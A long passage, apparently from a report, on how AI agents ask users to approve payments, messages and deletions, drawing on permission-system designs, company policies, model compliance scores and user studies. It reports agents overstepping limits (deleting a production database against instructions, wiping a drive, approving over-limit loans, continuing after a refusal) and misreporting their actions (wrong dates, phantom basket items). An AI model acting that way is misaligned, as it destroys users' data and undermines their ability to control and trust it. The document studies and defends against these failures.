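Every run in the timing comparison contained a planted mistake. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and in those runs the extra checks would only add time. The average time saved in real use would therefore be smaller. The participants were also watching the agent throughout, so the study did not measure how interruptions affect someone who is busy with something else.

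The model assumes that each step is between 87.5% and 93% reliable, based on earlier agents. Under the model, agents need fewer checks as they improve. If every step in the five-step example were 99% reliable, the only check needed would be the one at the end.

That would be dangerous if the last step were a payment. The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Its checks come after the steps they examine, so a check after the payment would find an error only after the money had gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but leave them to future work.

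Before an irreversible step such as a payment, the user has to see and approve exactly what the agent proposes to do. Stopping the agent one step earlier is not enough, because it could still make a mistake in the payment itself, such as entering the wrong amount. The software then has to carry out only the payment the user approved. Sample code in OpenAI's current developer guide applies a similar check to mouse clicks. After approval, it confirms that the intended control is still under the pointer, because the page may have changed.

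### Five ways to obtain approval

Asking at every commit action is only one option. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research systems that let users decide what an agent may do. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These systems obtain approval in several ways:

| Method | When the user decides | Main weakness |
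|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Just before the action | Many questions, which users may approve by reflex |
| Approval of a plan | Once, before the task starts | The plan can't include what the agent finds out later |
| Standing rules | In advance, for a kind of action | A rule may be too broad for a particular case |
| Automated review | Only if a model refers the action to the user | The model can be wrong, and the user may not know it decided |
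| Reuse of earlier approvals | The first time, and again when something differs | The earlier decision may not suit the new case |

Four of the five commercial agents asked users to approve actions one at a time, at least in some cases. ChatGPT did this for every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any of them in advance.

**Approval of a plan.** *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that uses a request or plan to work out what access the agent needs. The user can edit the permission before it takes effect, for example to limit access to July's calendar. *PAuth* proposes that a task should authorise only the specific operations it requires, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob, instead of transfers in general. This works well when the user can name the recipient and amount at the start, but less well for "book a room near the station for under $150", because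 the user hasn't seen the hotel or its cancellation terms. An agent could use an approved plan for the search and still ask before booking.

**Standing rules.** Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Such rules reduce the number of questions, but users also need to be able to change them. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Michael and Roesner could not find a way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw an agent's access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. In AC4A, removing one permission may have no effect because another still covers the same data.

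In **automated review**, a model decides whether an action needs the user's attention. In Codex this was a visible setting, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. Claude sometimes reviewed actions without telling the user. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and a record of the call marked approval as not required. This did little harm because a draft is easy to delete. But the setting's label suggested that the user would decide, and no setting turned the automatic review off. These findings come from outside tests of closed-source products, which the companies may have changed since.

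Yan cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Trying to finish a task may also sway a model's judgment. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how phone agents respond to permission pop-ups. Changing only the agent's task, with the same pop-up, substantially changed its decisions. Better instructions helped in some settings, but not reliably.

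### Reusing an approval without widening it

"Always allow" usually applies to a whole tool. If a user chooses it when an agent wants to email a brochure to a customer, the agent can then email any file to anyone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash to make such permissions narrower. It describes each call to a tool by four features:

φ = ⟨*l*<sub>i</sub>, *l*<sub>o</sub>, τ, *E*⟩

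These are where the data comes from (*l*<sub>i</sub>), where it goes (*l*<sub>o</sub>), how sensitive it is (τ) and what effects the call has (*E*), such as reading or deleting. An approval sets a boundary for all four. ConLeash then handles each new call as follows:

1. If the call breaks an absolute rule set by the user, ConLeash blocks it, even if an earlier approval would cover it.
2. If all four features fall within an approved boundary, the call goes ahead without a question.
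3. Otherwise ConLeash asks the user, offering permissions of different breadth, and turns the answer into a reusable rule.

Suppose an agent is answering a customer's question about a product, and the user has set a rule at the start that files from outside the project must never go to external recipients. The user lets the agent search the sales folder for prices, and later searches of that folder need no approval. When the agent tries to search the user's whole home directory, ConLeash asks for approval again. The agent then compresses a sensitive file it found there and tries to email the archive to the customer. ConLeash blocks the email because it has tracked where the archive's contents came from.

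On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 recorded sessions of real agents, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash to the ordinary choice between allowing a tool once and always. Participants chose its reusable permissions 3.5 times as often as "Always allow" for a whole tool. This shows that people like narrower permissions, but not that the permissions they chose were wise.

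Reusing an approval lets an agent ask once for many actions, but the user has no chance to catch an error in the later ones, so *d* is zero for them in the expected-loss rule. Reuse therefore suits actions with small losses. If a user gives an agent permission to email files from one folder to one colleague, the agent could send the wrong file from that folder, and the colleague may read it before anyone notices.

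Other systems try to predict what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing data with agents and used the findings to design a model that predicts permission decisions. Li and colleagues object that a prediction can't guarantee that an agent stays within a safety limit. Michael and Roesner add that two of the systems they reviewed update their rules from the user's choices but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. Someone who approves one unusual payment may not want to approve all similar ones.

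*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system for comparing such designs. The researchers tested six permission assistants, each involving the user in a different way, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. No assistant was best in every case, but user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the effort of deciding.

Some decisions need a person. In one example from the study, someone emails the user's agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and only the user may know which. A better model couldn't tell either if the mailbox doesn't contain the answer. The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't measure how carefully real people would answer an agent's questions.

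### What the request should show

A user can catch an error only if the request shows the detail that is wrong. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier edition of its developer guide, tells developers to have the agent explain the action, the risk and how it will apply the data or change. Before sharing private data, the agent should also state what it will share, who will receive it and why. Users deciding about an irreversible action also need to know what they can undo afterwards, and until when.

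| Kind | Details the user needs | What the user can undo, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Full address of every recipient, the text, and each attachment | "You can stop this email for 30 seconds after it is sent" |
| Payments | Payee, items and quantities, total with fees, and whether it repeats | "Free cancellation until 6 pm on Friday, then no refund" |
| Deletions | Number and names of the items, and whether they go to the trash | "You can restore these 200 emails until 4 January" |
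| Account changes | Old and new values, who gains access, and remaining ways to sign in | "You can remove access later, but not copies already made" |

A confirmation request should give the user the details they need to catch a mistake, such as a name, an amount and a date to compare with what they wanted. Instead of "Continue with booking?", an agent could ask, "Pay $250 to the Harbour Hotel for two nights from 12 March? You can cancel until 10 March for a $25 fee. I will keep your other booking until this one is confirmed." If the agent doesn't know the cancellation terms, it should say so, because the user may otherwise assume that cancelling is free.

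The software should take these details from the action itself, because the agent's description may be wrong. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in their first study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the list of steps showed a click on 4 July while the calendar on the screen showed 9 July. A user who saw only the agent's description would approve the wrong date.

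An unrelated system, also called Janus, shows the same weakness in an automated check. *Janus* (2026) tested a gate that compares the loan amount a model declares with the limit on what the model may approve. The gate refused every loan declared above the limit. But because it relied on the declared amount, it paid out loans for which the model had declared less than the amount requested, four in one series of tests and three in another.

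The best time to ask is usually just before the commit action, when the agent has the final price and has done all the safe work it can. OpenAI makes an exception for private data. The agent should ask before typing it, because a website may receive text before the form is submitted. OpenAI also allows an agent to combine several risky actions in one request if they are imminent and clearly defined. For example, one request could cover deleting ten named files, but not "anything similar I find later."

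The wording of a request can also push the user towards an answer. In Yan's experiment, the requests described the action without recommending that the user approve it.

### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's rules for its first computer-using agent, in January 2025, were brief. OpenAI trained the model to ask before actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. The agent declined banking transactions, and on sensitive sites such as email the user had to watch it work. The later *Computer use* guide sorts actions into three levels:

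| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The final step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent must ask just before acting | Deleting data; changing permissions or sharing; sending or posting; payments; subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications |
| Clear permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning |

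The middle level applies even to actions the user has requested. If a user dictates an email and names the recipient, the agent must still ask before sending it. This protects against both overreach and mistakes in carrying out the request. Leaving the final step of a password change to the user also avoids one form of lockout, since the user will know the new password.

These levels match reversibility only roughly. An agent must ask before unsubscribing from a newsletter, which the user could easily reverse. Yet it may upload a file without asking again if the original request allowed it, even though the recipient may keep a copy. Many apps also show a warning before a permanent deletion. The last example in the table weakens this protection, because the user never sees the warning if the agent accepts it. The agent must therefore ask the user before deleting.

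OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6.2, keeps the general principle that users should control purchases, data sharing, destructive changes and other hard-to-reverse actions. These guides are for developers building their own agents, so OpenAI's consumer products may follow somewhat different rules.

In its developer documentation, Google recommends close supervision of its computer-use feature, which is still in preview. It advises against using the feature for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where a serious error couldn't be corrected. This is stricter than asking for confirmation, but developers must still judge which errors can be corrected. Google's consumer product, Gemini, stops before checkout.

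Michael and Roesner tested how the permission settings for Anthropic's Claude worked in practice. They also describe two modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In auto mode, a model decides whether to approve each action, and another mode skips permission checks altogether.

### How often models follow the rules

OpenAI has published scores for how well its models follow its confirmation rules. The first Operator model asked when it should have in 92% of test cases. OpenAI reported 94% for the version that replaced it, including every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives separate scores for three kinds of action:

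| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Other confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Models do best on payments and important messages, where a mistake is likely to do the most harm. Scores for other confirmations have hardly changed between generations. A score of 0.93 means about seven failures in 100 test cases, but the card does not report the number of cases or how many failures came from not asking and how many from asking needlessly. Small differences, such as between 0.98 and 1.00, may be due to chance.

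GPT-5.6 Sol asked for permission far less often in DelegationBench's acting trials, but it didn't need to ask in many of those tasks, and the prompt had no confirmation policy like OpenAI's.

A model that asks at the right times about payments may still be careless with data. In another test, OpenAI put a user's changes in the way of a task to see whether models would overwrite those changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwriting, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. It both preserved the changes and completed the task correctly only 44% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5. The tests are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

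Dots run on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office tasks. It also reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that passing its alignment tests without failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

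### Instructions and enforced limits

OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message, which the model receives before the user's request. This lets the company change the policy quickly and lets developers adapt it to their own products. But the model still has to notice that the policy applies, remember it and follow it. The scores above measure how reliably it does so.

With an enforced limit, separate software holds the action until someone meets a condition, whatever the model outputs. If the limit is "no payment without approval", the payment service receives nothing until the user approves, even if the model fails to apply the rule, misinterprets it or follows instructions on a malicious web page.

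Li and colleagues describe an incident in which a Claude-powered agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single call. The agent's instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations, but nothing outside the model stopped the call. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw failed in the same way.

The loan experiment in *Janus* compared a lending limit in the model's instructions with one enforced by a gate. When the instructions included the limit, the model obeyed it, and the gate had nothing to stop. When the instructions omitted it, the model approved three loans above the limit, then six after the researchers fixed a problem with the units of the amounts. The gate refused all six, but an agent without it paid them. A good instruction may therefore be enough in most cases, and the gate covers those where the instruction is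 missing or fails.

Enforcement has to cover every route to the action. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT, it needed permission to use a connected Gmail account, but in agent mode it could open Gmail through a remote browser without that permission. The Model Context Protocol has a related gap. Its specification requires the agent's host application to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but the protocol can't check that the application has done so.

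A user can also turn enforcement off. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which the "Turbo mode" of Google Antigravity, a programming tool, approved actions automatically and reportedly led to the deletion of a user's entire drive.

Some limits are hard to enforce because software can't test whether an action meets them. It can compare a price with a $50 limit or a recipient with a list of contacts, but it can't tell whether a message is tactful or whether the user would like a particular coat. Limits like these have to remain instructions, with the user confirming any commit action they couldn't undo. On a screen, the software also has to recognise which taps are commit actions, and it may miss some.

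The service that carries out an action can best enforce a limit on it, because every agent's request must reach that service. OpenAI's current guide tells developers to apply limits in their own applications as well as in the model's instructions, but those limits would not apply to a separate agent that uses the same login outside the application. A bank that requires a fingerprint for each transfer stops both agents from transferring money on their own, and Apple's Stolen Device Protection, when active, does the same for password changes.

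## How people respond when an agent asks

A user who clicks "Allow" may not have read the request, understood what would happen or wanted it. The click leaves the same record whether the user read every word or only wanted to get rid of the pop-up.

Researchers can measure four things about people's responses:

- **Approval rate:** the share of requests that people approve.
- **Errors caught:** the share of wrong or unwanted actions that people refuse.
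- **Time spent:** how long people take to answer, including any time they spend setting rules.
- **Felt control:** how confident or in charge people say they feel.

The share of errors that people catch is the only direct measure of how well confirmation requests protect users. It is also the hardest to get, because someone has to know which actions were wrong. A company can count approvals in ordinary use, but to count caught errors it has to plant errors or review the actions afterwards.

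In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, in some cases after generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Many mistakes by device agents are also hidden. For example, an email addressed to the wrong Daniel looks like any other email.

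### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 to compare three ways of involving the user. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day that included email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, including booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, which gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

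The three designs were:

- **Approval of every action** (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people): a model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight necessary actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

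| Result | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, people with standing rules blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked it 14.5 points less often than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8).

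People who were asked to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions but only about 40% of the overreach, so they could tell the two apart, though far from perfectly.

Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% compared with approving every action, but they did not reliably save time. Participants spent about 31 seconds setting the rules and 98 seconds answering the remaining requests. The rules could save more time over weeks of use, because a user sets them only once.

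People took about eight seconds per request when every action needed their approval, and 12 seconds when a model reviewed the actions first. The model had removed many of the easy cases, so people may have spent the extra time on harder decisions.

### Which overreach people approved

The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when the assistant asked. Participants with standing rules saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category.

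| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
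| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

People were most wary of the public post but showed no such caution about permanent deletion. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 12 allowed the deletion, the same number as allowed the travel insurance. With so few people, the true rate for the deletion could be anywhere from about 21% to 52%. The file was an old timesheet, which people may not have minded losing, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore the word "permanently" if the file mattered to them.

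Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which many users would probably consider helpful. Yan counts it as overreach because nobody had asked for it when the assistant proposed it, but a user who approves the call has authorised it. The blocking rate therefore does not distinguish lapses of attention from offers that people were glad to accept.

### Why "ask" protected so little

The 35 participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four categories. Participants decided only the other 26 rules in advance, choosing "allow" for 10 and "never" for 16.

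The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 fell under "ask" rules, and participants refused 66 and approved 133. Participants therefore approved, when asked, about 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

"Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no necessary ones. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

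People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, while people who reviewed every action approved only 40.3%. This gap is harder to explain. Selection accounts for some of it, since the most cautious participants may have chosen "never" and so seen no requests. But even with all 245 actions included, 60.4% went ahead. People who have set rules may assume that anything still reaching them is probably acceptable. The experiment can't test this, because the designs differed in several ways.

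Participants didn't notice the weaker protection. Their ratings of effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the system didn't differ reliably between standing rules and the other designs. People who let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions felt about as much in control as people who let through an average of 2.8.

Yan suggests that before users choose "ask", the software should show them which actions the agent would ask about and how often. After a user approves several similar actions, the software could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients.

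Participants could not lose money or data, which may have made them more careless than they would be with their own accounts. But seven of the 18 actions were overreach, a much higher share than users would normally see, and this may have kept participants alert. The automated review was also unusually good, because the model sent every overreach action to the user. A model that missed some would have protected people less.

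Yan randomly assigned the early participants to a design, but later recruited extra people for standing rules alone. Results were similar in the early group, where standing rules blocked 25.0 points less than approval of every action and 19.0 points less than automated review. However, only 16 people in that group had standing rules. After a stricter correction for testing several differences at once, the gap with approval of every action remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the gap with automated review did not (p = 0.068).

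### More confidence, no more errors caught

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether better explanations help people catch mistakes. They ran three studies at Microsoft with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

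The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers added a checklist, a list of assumptions and links to the evidence to the agent's usual display. Each participant judged four finished answers, half of them wrong, with each version. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. The improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

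Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. Among people who had accepted a wrong answer, it rose from 3.64 to 4.82. The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. With 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. Only the rise among people who had accepted a wrong answer has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

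Checking a finished answer is also different from approving an action. Participants who checked answers had about five minutes and could search the web, but still missed nearly half of the errors. People in Yan's experiment responded in about ten seconds.

### Watching an agent work

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked what people would want from a computer use agent. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, with 20 employees of a large technology company. Participants typed instructions, and a researcher in another room controlled the mouse. The tasks involved renting holiday accommodation or shopping online, and included a purchase, a message to another person and a deliberate mistake by the "agent".

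Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before irreversible steps, such as a purchase they couldn't cancel. But they did not expect to watch it closely, because then using the agent would save them little time. One pointed out that an interrupt button is no use to someone who isn't looking at the screen. Another expected people to stop hesitating over small payments, such as paying for a pizza, once the agent had got the first few right.

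These are stated preferences, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would catch an error. The preferences still create a difficulty for designers, because a user who hasn't watched the earlier steps has to judge the final one from the confirmation alone.

Watching an agent work also has problems. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Northeastern University and elsewhere, built 16 websites that each contained a dark pattern. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data or a false claim that an offer is about to end. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight recordings of OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious of six agents in an earlier test. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

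People avoided more of the manipulative designs when overseeing the agent. Avoidance improved on ten of the 16 websites, stayed the same on four and fell on two. The paper's text reports improvement in 14 tasks, which is correct only if the four ties count as improvements. Tran's Northeastern news article, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, reports that people fell for the designs more often when supervising, but the study's figures show the opposite.

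Among people working alone, 33.3% avoided the harmful default setting, compared with 80.0% of those overseeing Operator. Each percentage is based on about 11 people. The study also did not run the same recordings without a supervisor, so the improvement may have come more from Operator's choices than from the people overseeing it.

People supervising an agent reported seeing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They followed the agent's path and paid little attention to the rest of the page. One said of the product options, "I did not even see other ones." Many avoided a trick without recognising it, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected.

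Pausing for approval did not always help. In the earlier test, Operator stopped to ask before creating an account, but only 25% of the people overseeing it avoided a registration that the website didn't require. Many participants considered such registrations normal. Asking for confirmation doesn't protect users when both they and the agent are inclined to accept the action.

### What a 93% approval rate means

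Most figures from everyday use come from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

They may be, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose a share *h* of requests is harmful. The user refuses a share *d* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then:

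approval rate = 1 − *h* × *d* − (1 − *h*) × *f*

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch harmful requests. If 3% of requests are harmful, a careful user who refuses exactly those approves 97%. A careless user who misses all of them but accidentally refuses 3% of the harmless requests also approves about 97%. The rate is even less informative when harmful requests are rarer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves all of them without reading.

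Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they consider some of its requests. This doesn't prove that they ignore requests to approve a single command, since a command is more likely to be fine as it stands than a plan, which contains many choices a user may want to change.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 943.

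The testers were much less vigilant than the participants in Yan's experiment, who refused up to 59.6% of overreach, but the conditions differed in many ways. The testers saw one dangerous request among many routine ones, and it appeared as a command rather than a plain description. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects.

A catch rate of 13.6% barely passes the one-in-eight mark above which asking about the previous section's $200 order was worthwhile.

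Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default in Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It therefore had an interest in the outcome. Its earlier evaluation was less favorable to the model, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In that evaluation, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

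### Programmers and other users

Programmers have good reasons to approve an agent's requests quickly. Version history often makes the effects of a careless approval easy to undo, and they may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

Some programmers stop approving actions in advance and intervene later instead. An Anthropic study, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same rise in automatic approval and attributes the agent's growing autonomy partly to users' trust. Intervening later can fix a faulty edit,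 but it can't recall an email or an instant transfer.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

The requests programmers get from agents can also be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the code in that file does.

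Consumers could be better reviewers than programmers because they may receive fewer requests, and those requests can be much clearer. "Pay $250 to the Harbour Hotel", for example, needs no technical knowledge. But more of consumers' approvals lead to messages and payments that they can't take back, and they may be answering on a phone while doing something else. Claude Code's approval rate is therefore a poor predictor of how users of Muse or Dots will respond.

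### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Web browser warnings are a well-known precedent. A browser warns people when it can't verify a website's identity, but the cause is often a badly configured site rather than an attack. People who click past the warning usually come to no harm, so they learn to click past the next one.

Yan cites several older studies of such warnings and of app permissions, which found that people may overlook or misunderstand permission requests and that a warning has to fit the way non-experts think about the danger. One of them, a 2015 study of browser warnings by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, treated understanding a warning and obeying it as separate outcomes. This distinction also applies to agents, since a user may refuse a request without understanding it, as some of the people overseeing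 Operator did.

The best evidence that people get used to agents' prompts comes from Anthropic's paid testers. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% refusal rate, asking about the $200 order would save the user an average of $0.20 but take $0.50 worth of their time.

That drop has other possible causes. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. They may also have been tired, or have reasonably concluded that an agent that had made 50 harmless requests was unlikely to make a harmful one. A participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described that reasoning, saying that once the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless."

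Yan's experiment can't settle the question because each participant had a single session of about 11 minutes. The 48-person test of checkpoints described earlier was not designed to settle it either.

To show that people become habituated to device agents' requests, researchers would need to follow ordinary users for several weeks. The software would occasionally show a false request, such as a payment to the wrong person, and cancel the action whatever the user answered. Researchers would randomly assign each user to see the false request after five genuine ones or after 100. If users caught fewer false requests after seeing more genuine ones, exposure to requests would be the cause. Researchers would also have to count how often users refused genuine requests, because someone who refuses every request will catch all the false ones.

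Changing the appearance of some false requests would help distinguish habituation from tiredness. A habituated user should pay more attention to a request that looks new, while a tired user is likely to miss false requests whether they look new or familiar. Telling all participants how often the agent makes mistakes would reduce the effect of growing trust.

With one false request per person, the study would need about 105 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. False requests would also have to be rare, since users who expect a test will read more carefully than usual.

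### Approval as evidence of consent

An approval is good evidence of consent if the request described the action accurately, the user had time to read it and could refuse, and the agent then did exactly what it described. A record that the user clicked "approve" doesn't by itself show that any of these conditions were met.

People sometimes approve actions they have said they don't want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they felt about eight kinds of action, including permanently deleting an old record they hadn't asked the assistant to touch. In the standing-rules group, 56 requests were for a kind of overreach that the participant had said the assistant should never carry out. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

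Some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, and others may have clicked without thinking. The experiment did not record people's reasons, and the approvals look identical without them. Yan also asked participants at the end whether each completed action was "Fine with it" or "Not what I wanted". A product could ask the same question the next day about a few actions the user had approved. Frequent regrets would be a sign that the approvals were not informed.

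Permissions set in advance are no more reliable a guide to what people want. The survey in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* found that participants often gave an agent too much or too little access to their data.

Software can also interpret an approval too broadly. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through and found that the model had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, and approval of one action did not cover a similar one later.

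Refusals can be ambiguous too. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limit. A user who denies a payment to a hotel may object to the price, the hotel or the whole trip, and the agent can't tell which from a press of "Deny". If it then books a different hotel, it does so without any recorded approval from the user.

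Tang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which signs of manipulation it flagged. For a disputed payment, the exact text of the request and the time the user took to answer would also be useful. Answering a long request after half a second would suggest that the user hadn't read it. Answering after 30 seconds would be weaker evidence that the user had read it, because they may have been looking at something else.
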